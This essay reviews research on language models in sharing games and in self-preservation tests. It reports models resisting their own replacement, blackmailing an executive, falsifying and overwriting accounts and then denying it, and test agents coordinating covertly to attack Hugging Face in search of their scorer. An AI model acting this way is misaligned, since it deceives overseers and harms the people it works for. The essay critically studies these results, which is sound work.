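Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight language models divide money with another participant. Because small changes in wording can affect a model's answers, they wrote ten versions of the instructions with the same meaning and ran each ten times. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, using units such as dollars, bitcoin and kilograms of rice.

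Most of the models usually split the money evenly. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that kept the larger share more often than the others did.

This is more generous than people are, but it closely matches what people say is right. Niszczota and Antoniou note that people asked which split is most appropriate usually choose an even one. The models' answers may therefore reflect the norm they learned more than how much they would give up to follow it. Einwiller and colleagues suggest several explanations, including training, a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer, and the possibility that the models have no self-interest.

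*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when it plays the dictator game. Under a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% of the money. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when "selfish" replaced "generous", which is still nearly as much as the average person gives.

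They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler components called features. They found 2,048 features that consistently differed between the generous and selfish prompts, and copied the values of some of them from one condition into the other. One group of 328 features was relatively more active on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics. Setting these features to their "selfish" values while the model processed the generous prompt reduced its giving by 10.3 percentage points. Another group of similar size was more active on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. Changing those features in the same way reduced giving by only 1.0 point.

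The researchers also used the differences between the two conditions to push the model towards generosity or selfishness when the prompt assigned no character. This changed its choices in the ultimatum and public goods games too, but barely affected its answers to three arithmetic puzzles. The largest effect they mention was in the trust game, in which an investor sends money to a partner, the experimenters multiply it, and the partner decides how much to return. The model normally invested 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when they pushed it one way and 2.8% when they pushed it the other.

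The experiment is good evidence that a model's choices in different sharing games partly depend on the same internal features, and that people can adjust those features. It is weaker evidence that the model is generous, because the model gave away much more than people do in one game but invested much less in the trust game, where people typically send about half their money.

### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

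Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether this makes them less cooperative. They took their title from a 2012 paper in which David Rand and colleagues reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more. Rand's team concluded that people may be cooperative by instinct and become more selfish on reflection. The human finding is in doubt. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments and found that time pressure made almost no difference to contributions when they counted all participants, including the many who missed the deadline.

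The effect on models was much larger. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which normally answers without reasoning in steps first, contributed in 96 of 100 one-off public goods games with four players. When Li and Shirado had it reason through five or six steps before answering, it contributed about 60% less often. With 15 steps, it contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

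They also compared four pairs of models, each with and without built-in reasoning, and ran every game 100 times.

| Models, without and with reasoning | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
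| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning model in every pair was less generous, but Claude was still very cooperative with reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 was already uncooperative without it. In the dictator game, even the reasoning models gave about as much as people do, or more. Gemini's reasoning model handed over 30% of its points in one game and refused to cooperate 97% of the time in another, which would be odd for a selfish agent.

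A possible explanation is that the models treated the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma as exam questions. Economics textbooks use both to teach that a rational player won't cooperate, and a model that works step by step is more likely to reach the textbook answer. In one trial, the last of GPT-4o's five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt didn't include an instruction to maximise its own points. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the textbook answer in the dictator game is to give nothing, and the models didn't follow it.

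Whatever the cause, the behaviour reduced what groups earned. Over ten rounds, models in groups of four GPT-4os earned an average of 3,932 points each, compared with 740 in groups of four o1s. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. In a university press release that appeared on SciTechDaily as *AI Is Learning to Be Selfish, Study Warns* (2025), Shirado worries that people might prefer a model that helps them get ahead of others. This concern resembles Hendrycks's argument about competition, though here the selfish motive could be entirely the user's.

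Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a longer game that also let players enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round they received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups to join, and decided how much to contribute. In one group, players also got tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the other player one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

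People in the original version of this game contributed an average of 18.3 tokens out of 20, or about 92%, far above the usual 38%. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't use built-in reasoning, contributed about as much, at 18.7. GPT-4o contributed 13.7, and OpenAI's reasoning models ranged from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. The averages for o1-preview and for o3-mini at that setting come from single runs, so they may not be reliable. To keep order, people punished more often than they rewarded, whereas the more cooperative models nearly always rewarded.

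People who contribute about 38% of their endowment in ordinary public goods games can contribute over 90% when allowed to punish free-riders, though they are no less selfish by nature. Human self-interest is therefore a poor guide to how much people will cooperate unless we also know the rules of the game.

### Newer models

Tests on more recent models don't support the simple rule in the press release that the smarter an AI system becomes, the more selfishly it behaves. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, ten of which were cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between developers explained more of the variation in cooperation than differences in model size, generation or reasoning ability did.

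Cooperation rates showed no common trend over time either. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The overall percentages are hard to compare because the frontier models played only one trial of each game against each opponent and faced only fixed strategies, while the smaller models also played each other. But the gap remains if we count only moves made after the other player had cooperated. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

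The last round of a repeated game is especially informative because nobody can retaliate afterwards. People cooperate in that round about 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round and in none of them in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation looks like a means of earning points. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have applied the reasoning that favours betrayal in the last round.

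de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found a similar split among Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds. Some kept cooperating to the end, while others consistently defected in the last round. The researchers also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. The newer models nearly always cooperated in it, but older ones without reasoning often failed to. Some of the older models' uncooperative choices in other games may therefore have been mistakes rather than selfishness.

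The older models also responded to the emotions shown in the other player's picture, which shouldn't matter to someone who only wants points. They cooperated 54.6% of the time when the picture showed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both had cooperated, and 43.6% of the time when it showed competitive ones, such as joy after exploiting the model. People react to such expressions too. The newer models relied more on the other player's actions and reputation.

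*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a result that looks much bleaker, but its prompts told every model to maximise its own points. In one-off games, all the recent models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Defecting correctly followed that instruction, so the result is evidence of obedience and competence, not of a selfish motive.

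They also tested ways to get such agents to cooperate. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in one-off games. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised the average to 0.59, and letting players agree on binding payments to each other raised it to 0.80. Information about a new partner's past behaviour helped much less, raising it only to between 0.23 and 0.32.

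Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people kept switching to the models that earned the most. The more cooperative models died out without any of these arrangements, but cooperation rose to nearly 100% with repetition or binding payments. Competition between self-interested agents can therefore favour cooperation or its absence, depending on the rules. Salib and Goldstein argue along similar lines when they recommend giving AI systems the right to make contracts.

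### Points that a model can't spend

A person who gives away £3 in an experiment goes home with £3 less. A language model that gives away 50 points loses nothing it could have used, and usually nobody receives them. The model therefore sacrifices nothing if it splits the points evenly and gains nothing if it keeps them. A better test would give the model a task and make it share something the task requires, such as computing time. Contests over energy between simulated agents are somewhat closer to such a test.

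Models have also probably been trained on many papers about these experiments, which most human participants haven't read. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that a game would be repeated, partly because the models might have learned from published research that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because it appears so often in training text.

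The results also vary widely between experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's experiments but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's cooperation games. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost everything in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiments. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that without reasoning it cooperated in 100% of prisoner's dilemmas, however much of the game's history it could see. In Affonso's games, Llama cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated, and slightly more often after its partner defected.

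Wording may be part of the reason. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner, whereas Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters and listed the payoffs. The experiments also differed in their opponents and number of rounds, so we can't be sure that wording made a difference. Einwiller and colleagues found a clearer effect of wording. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin".

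People are sensitive to wording too. In an experiment that Varda Liberman and colleagues published in 2004, roughly two thirds of players cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game", but only about a third did when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Those names suggest different kinds of behaviour, though, while "BTC" and "Bitcoin" mean the same thing. If switching between two equivalent terms can change how much a model gives away, a single percentage is not a good measure of how selfish the model is.

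A model that divides real money will usually do so on someone's behalf, and that person will get whatever it keeps. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge choices in the dictator and ultimatum games. Participants rated a model's offers on someone's behalf as less appropriate than the same offers from a human dictator, and thought it more appropriate to reject an offer in the ultimatum game if it came from a model. But they objected no more to a model rejecting an offer than to a person doing so. Other people may therefore be less willing to accept a selfish offer from a model than from its user, even when the user told the model to make it.

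## Tests of self-preservation in language models

A language model has nothing to lose in sharing games, but it may have more at stake when a company asks the model whether to replace it. Asking a model directly whether it wants to survive reveals little, because post-training can teach it to say no. Researchers have therefore studied what models recommend, and sometimes what they do, when they might be replaced.

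### One upgrade, judged from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, had 23 models judge the same software upgrades twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. In one scenario, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was told that it was supporting a company's operations and that a new system had beaten it on three tests, by about 9, 1 and 5 percentage points. It advised the company to keep the current system, saying the new one might not fit as well with existing safety and audit procedures, although the scenario included no such procedures. When given the same scores in the role of the new system, it called the switch a strategic advantage.

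The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios, each with scores on three to five tests. The replacement's average score was higher in every scenario, typically by about 2 points and at most by 5. The researchers combined 23 descriptions of the model's role with 29 ways of presenting the other system and 55 final questions, so that the results wouldn't depend on a particular phrase.

The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model chooses itself in both roles. Choosing the old system in both roles doesn't count toward the rate, since a small improvement may not be worth the trouble of switching. A perfectly consistent model would score 0%, and one that chose at random between the two systems would score 25%.

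| Self-preservation rate | Models |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.5%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.8%), GPT-5.1 (20.3%) |
| 25% to 40% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.7%), Phi-4 (27.5%), Llama 3.3 70B (28.5%), GPT-5 Nano (28.5%), GPT-5 (31.8%), Qwen3 30B Thinking (33.2%), DeepSeek V3.2 (39.9%) |
| 40% to 60% | Qwen3 8B (41.6%), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (42.1%), DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale (44.2%), GPT-5 Mini (46.2%), DeepSeek R1 (49.4%), gpt-oss-120b (51.5%), gpt-oss-20b (54.8%), Olmo 3.1 32B (56.6%) |
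| Above 60% | GPT-5.2 (61.3%), Llama 3.1 8B (66.2%), Qwen3 30B Instruct (76.6%), Mistral Nemo (76.9%), Grok 4 Fast (77.7%) |

More capable models didn't consistently have higher or lower self-preservation rates. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did well on a set of hard science questions, but their rates were 61.3% and 3.5%. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in the table, so these rates may not hold for the stronger models released since.

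Despite its low rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave advice that depended on its role in more than a quarter of scenarios, usually to its own disadvantage. It opposed itself in both roles in 23.7% of scenarios and backed itself in both roles in 3.7%. Grok 4 Fast never opposed itself in both roles.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers used models' real names and published test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made it too deferential. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although both had better scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A wish to survive doesn't obviously explain this preference for a model from the same company, since either successor would replace it.

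### What raises and lowers the rate

Models favoured themselves most when the replacement was less than 2 points better. Here a sensible manager might well keep the old system, because switching takes time and can go wrong. But the models warned about the risks of switching when they were the system in use and dismissed those risks when they were the replacement. One model noted in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests, then wrote, "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs".

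To check whether the models were merely cautious, the researchers also had them judge the upgrades as outside evaluators. gpt-oss-20b's verdict as an evaluator matched its verdict as the replacement in about 81% of scenarios, but matched its verdict as the system in use in only about 51%. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from models favoring themselves when they were the system in use.

Reasoning before answering reduced the bias in all three comparisons that the researchers designed to test this effect. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest. Qwen3 8B scored 85.6% without reasoning and 41.6% with it, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B scored 43 points lower than the ordinary version. But the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 scored slightly higher than the ordinary version.

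Reasoning made models less cooperative in Li and Shirado's sharing games, but it makes them less partial here. Both results would make sense if reasoning moves a model towards the textbook answer, which is not to cooperate in a sharing game and to follow the test scores in an upgrade decision.

Reasoning may also help a model recognize a test. In its reasoning, one model suggested that the question might be a trick and concluded that the safe answer was to recommend further evaluation. To check whether such suspicions were hiding a stronger bias, the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with them in two models. The self-preservation rate didn't rise in either. They couldn't do this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned self-interest or a conflict of interest in 42.6% of its outputs.

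The rate also depended on how the prompt described the successor. When the prompt said the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one, the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% for Qwen3 30B Instruct and from 33.2% to 16.7% for the reasoning version. Mentioning a competitor raised both rates by about 5 points. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist a break in their identity and resist less when the successor seems to continue it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The reasoning model's rate varied by about 15 points between runs anyway, and a human manager might also expect fewer problems with an updated version of familiar software than with a new product.

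Direct instructions had larger effects. Telling the two Qwen models to accept replacement reduced their rates to 32.1% and 3.2%. In a separate experiment, the prompt described the system in use as more likely to produce malicious code or unsafe software, and its replacement as equally capable and safer. The six models tested had rates between 31% and 78%. Three scored lower than in the ordinary scenarios and three scored higher, so the security risk did not reliably make models more willing to accept replacement.

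### People on opposite sides of a lawsuit

People also judge the same facts differently depending on their role. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Half played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and half played the defendant. Each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and accurate guesses earned a reward. Each pair of plaintiff and defendant then had 30 minutes to settle. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes they argued.

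Plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When the researchers asked another group to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing, the gap fell to $4,676 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. People expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

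The students in this experiment had identical information and still disagreed enough to prevent some settlements, whereas Fearon's account of war traces lasting disagreement between rational sides to private information. If AI systems are biased in the same way as the students, sharing evidence with them may not be enough to reach a deal.

Nobody's survival was at stake in the lawsuit, though the students' grades depended on the settlement. Other experiments suggest that a role can bias people even when they have no reason to favour one side. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, assigned people to act as prosecutors or defence lawyers and, after they had left the role, asked them to predict the court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured their old side, even with a substantial reward for accuracy. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found a similar bias in law students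 within 40 minutes of assigning them a side. Reminding them that prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy didn't reduce the bias.

Models could therefore score high on Migliarini and colleagues' test out of loyalty to an assigned role. Some of the prompts invited advocacy. One included the instruction that the model "must speak as the system described", and another included the question "Should we fight to retain it?" A model that treated this as a request to argue for its side would back itself in both roles without caring whether it existed. Comparing its answers with an outside evaluator's can't distinguish this loyalty from self-preservation. Because the replacement had better scores, a model with either motive would usually agree with a neutral judge when cast as the replacement and often disagree when cast as the old system.

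A better test would ask a model to speak for an unrelated system, such as a twenty-year-old payroll program. Role loyalty would be enough to explain the result if the model defended the program as stubbornly as it defends itself, but would be a much weaker explanation if it defended only itself. Researchers could also show the model the scores before telling it which side it was on. In another experiment, Babcock's group tried this with people and found much less disagreement when participants learned their side only after reading the file.

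Migliarini and colleagues say that the rate measures preferences, not the motives behind them. The rate is still useful to anyone who wants impartial advice about an upgrade, because the advice may be bad whether the model is trying to protect its own existence or its client.

### A financial agent with its job at stake

Recommending that a company keep old software is fairly harmless. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, tested whether models would also falsify accounts. They had four models manage a company's financial data over five years, in five runs each. They told the models in the prompt that consecutive losses would lead to the agent's dismissal and that people might not fully monitor its work. The company made a profit for two years, then a loss for three.

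Every report was accurate in the profitable years. In the three years of losses, 31 of the 60 reports showed a false profit, and in 23 cases the agent also overwrote the raw data. False reports rose from 7 out of 20 in the first of those years to 14 out of 20 in the third. When the researchers asked about the changes, three of the four models denied making them, even after seeing the evidence.

The agent's task was to report the results accurately, so a wish to complete the task doesn't explain hiding a loss well. Fear of dismissal could explain it, but a loss is also bad news for the company, and an agent might hide it to please the board or because it has read about accountants who hid losses. Comparing good years with bad ones can't separate these motives, but running the experiment with a company that loses money and an agent whose job is safe would help.

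Lu and colleagues then gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas about threats such as bankruptcy or a more efficient competitor. In each dilemma, the model could act ethically and risk shutdown, or protect itself in a way that might harm people. The researchers asked the model to write a "superficial thought" that users would see and a hidden "inner thought" that would guide its actions, and to end each with a choice.

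| Model | Harmful choice in the thought users see | Harmful choice in the "inner" thought | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that many models are willing to cause harm to survive and hide this willingness. But asking a model for both a public thought and a secret one may itself suggest that the two should differ, since a fictional character has little need for private thoughts that match what they say in public. Hidden bad intentions are also a poor explanation for the results from Qwen3 30B Thinking, because its supposedly secret thoughts were much more ethical than its public ones.

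A follow-up experiment gives more reason for doubt. When Lu and colleagues asked for only one thought, Llama 3.1 8B made the harmful choice 4.1% of the time, compared with 45.9% in its "inner" thoughts. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 8.2% and 25.8%. The researchers accept that nobody knows how to reveal a model's real thoughts, and describe their method as a first exploration.

The single-thought version is probably a better guide to behaviour, and small additions to the prompt changed its results a lot. Qwen3 8B's rate rose from 8.2% to 46.4% when the prompt stressed that the model's mission mattered most and that shutdown would make it useless. Reminding it of its value to society raised the rate to only 14.6%. This suggests that concern for the task had a large effect, although the first addition also said that the model would become nothing more than an inactive entity, which may also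 have appealed to a fear of death.

The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation. Harmful choices became more common when they strengthened the pattern and less common when they weakened it. Developers might be able to use the pattern to detect or reduce such choices. The finding doesn't show that a model is concerned for itself, because a model playing a frightened character might produce the same pattern.

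Lu and colleagues compare their models to people, drawing on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory that we attend to basic needs such as survival before higher ones such as morality. The evidence from people in mortal danger is mixed, and what they do depends partly on the rules and on who enforces them. In a 2012 study of 18 shipwrecks over three centuries, the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson found that crew members survived more often than passengers, and men more often than women, which suggests that many people saved themselves first. But on the Titanic, where officers gave women and children priority, about three quarters of the women survived and only about a fifth of the men.

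### Energy and poison

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* describes a simulation in which agents had to find energy on a 30-by-30 grid. The design follows Sugarscape, a 1990s computer model of a simple society. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and an agent died when it ran out. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

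In the harshest test, the researchers placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. An attack could at best give the killer about 20 more steps. GPT-4o attacked in most of these trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Some agents were polite to their victims, including one that wrote "No hard feelings" after explaining that it had to attack because its energy was low.

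The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but the results only partly support this. GPT-4o attacked and its smaller version didn't, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, also large models, never attacked. The comparison is also rough because each model had perhaps six trials.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* describes another experiment, in which the prompt told eight models to collect a treasure. Seven always complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed a poisoned area that would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time. GPT-4o Mini's compliance also fell to a third, from half on the safe path.

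An agent might avoid the poison to preserve itself, or because it expects to die before reaching the treasure and so has little reason to set off. The experiment would better distinguish these explanations if the agent could be sure of delivering the treasure before it died.

The results of the two experiments also don't fit a single survival instinct very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials but crossed the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave away energy that it needed to live. An animal with a strong survival instinct would presumably avoid both starvation and poison. These models seem to have responded to each situation separately, perhaps because each resembled different things that people have written.

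### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known test of self-preservation. Models acted as Alex, an email agent at an invented company. The company's emails showed that an executive planned to replace Alex that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately made other ways of stopping the replacement look hopeless.

The researchers tested 16 models and varied whether Alex faced replacement and whether there was a conflict over goals. In one version, Alex had the goal of serving American interests, and its replacement would have different goals. In another, Alex had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities but work better. A third version kept the conflict over goals but removed the threat of replacement, and gave Alex a chance to leak secret documents to a rival company that seemed to share its goal.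 The table shows results for five of the models, and each figure is based on 100 trials.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement with different goals | Blackmail: replacement with the same goals | Leak: conflict over goals, no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |

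GPT-4.1 behaved as though it cared about its assigned goal and not about itself. It usually resorted to blackmail when its replacement would abandon the goal, but never when the two systems had the same priorities. We would expect this from instrumental convergence, in which survival matters only as a means to a goal. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive almost equally often in both cases, so its assigned goal can't explain most of its blackmail. Concern for survival might, but there are other possible explanations. Some models doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, or reasoned that their shutdown must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Anthropic suspects a combination of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

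Other 2025 experiments found that some AI agents resisted shutdown while working on a task. The researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that conflicting instructions might explain this better than a goal of self-preservation. An agent given two conflicting instructions may follow the wrong one even if it has no goal of preserving itself.

### The role-play objection

Boudry thinks the blackmail test shows only that Claude is good at continuing a story. In his essay for Human Progress, he describes the set-up as ham-fisted, with every detail pointing towards blackmail. Sympathetic colleagues even discussed Alex's shutdown as if someone were about to execute a friend. He quotes Séb Krier, who says that such behaviour is role-play that depends heavily on context, rather than a fixed property of models. A model given a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say,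 just as it would write romance if given a romance novel.

In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) argues that ideas about people affect how researchers both build and interpret these tests. By calling software an agent, for example, researchers assume the agency they later claim to find. Costa thinks the main danger comes from incoherent systems combined with people's tendency to see them as persons, especially when companies and armies use these systems.

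These criticisms are strongest against treating the percentages as forecasts. Anthropic's researchers rewrote the scenarios repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave, so we can infer almost nothing from a 96% blackmail rate about how often an ordinary office assistant would blackmail anyone. But the suggestive details can't fully explain the blackmail. In a control version, Alex was still an agent with access to the compromising emails but faced no threat and no conflict over goals, and no model resorted to blackmail.

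Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the trials in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that models misbehave because they recognise the situation as fiction. It doesn't refute the objection altogether, because a model can continue the part of a fictional character who thinks the situation is real without believing anything itself. Anthropic cautions that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect the process that produces its behaviour.

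Role-play can still cause real harm. *Are Misaligned LLMs Acting Out Sci-Fi Stories?* suggests that a model may learn a pattern from stories about rogue AI and then follow it in a real situation, without treating the situation as fiction. An executive who receives a threatening email from such a model has the same problem whatever led the model to send it. The same was true for the company whose systems AI agents broke into in July 2026. Boudry largely accepts this, and says that a model's capacity to slip into something that works like deception is reason enough not to give it unrestricted access to your emails and bank account.

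A model's motive matters more for predicting what it will do next and deciding how to stop it, because a less dramatic prompt, reassurance about the task and a promise to store the model would each address a different motive. If the model is only arguing for its assigned side, the simplest remedy is to ask a system with no role in the decision.

### What each test can separate

None of these tests can distinguish a model that values its own survival from one that consistently plays a character who does, but some rule out other explanations better than others. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with agents that faced shutdown or replacement are among the more informative because they varied the threat to the agent separately from the threat to its task.

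| Test | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an upgrade in both roles (Migliarini and colleagues) | Favouring one's own side from general caution about upgrades | Role loyalty, simulated self-interest and concern for survival |
| Managing accounts under threat of dismissal (Lu and colleagues) | Falsifying accounts from completing the task, which was to report accurately | Concern for survival, loyalty to the company and simulated self-interest |
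| Writing public and "inner" thoughts (Lu and colleagues) | What a model writes for users from what it writes as a secret | A hidden concern for survival and the private thoughts of a character |
| Competing for energy (*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*) | Self-preservation from task completion and role loyalty, since agents had no task or side to defend | Simulated self-interest and concern for survival |
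| Crossing poison to reach treasure (*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*) | Refusing a deadly task from refusing the task in general | Concern for survival and a belief that a dead agent can't complete the task |
| Blackmail with and without a conflict over goals (Anthropic) | Defending an assigned goal from resisting replacement for other reasons | Concern for survival, simulated self-interest and distrust of the successor |
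| Changing one threat at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | Resistance that depends on the task from resistance that depends on the agent's own fate | Concern for survival and a consistent portrayal of it |

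## Loyalty and sacrifice among AI agents

When a model argues against its own replacement, it is unclear what it would be protecting. A selfish person protects one body and one set of memories, but a selfish AI might protect the copy currently running, the weights that all its copies share, its developer's whole family of products, or a group of agents it works with. Hendrycks even counts AIs as selfish if they favour other AIs over people, although an individual system might lose by doing so.

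### What an AI's self might be

Suppose the hospital runs 40 copies of its scheduling agent, one for each department. They share weights, but each has its own notes and conversations. If the hospital closes the cardiology copy, that copy has a reason to object if it cares about its own run, but not if it cares about the weights, because 39 other copies still use them. Now suppose the hospital lets every copy finish its work and then switches to the developer's next model. No run ends early and the product family continues, but the old weights are no longer used. In a study by Migliarini and colleagues, two models resisted replacement less when the successor was a fine-tuned version of the old system. This would fit a concern for the weights or the family, though the evidence was weak.

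People rarely have to ask what counts as their own survival, because a person's body, memories and character normally stay together. The philosopher Derek Parfit used an imaginary machine that duplicates people to ask whether survival requires being the same person, or only that someone with the right memories and character carries on. For AI models the question is a practical one, because software companies routinely copy them.

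Copies of an AI model with the same weights don't necessarily have the same interests, just as identical twins don't. Suppose a hospital uses 40 copies as schedulers. They share a goal if they all want the hospital's patients to be seen quickly, but they will compete for the same scanner if each wants its own department's patients to be seen first.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) study how models treat each other. To do this, they had to define the possible beneficiary. They chose the assistant persona within a single conversation, but acknowledge that this choice is contestable. Other candidates include the model as a whole and even a single forward pass, which produces only one token and so would have very little future to protect.

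### The July 2026 break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents working for a group. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal one. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face.

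The agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about this scorer. But OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

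METR used AI analysts to identify the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
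| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

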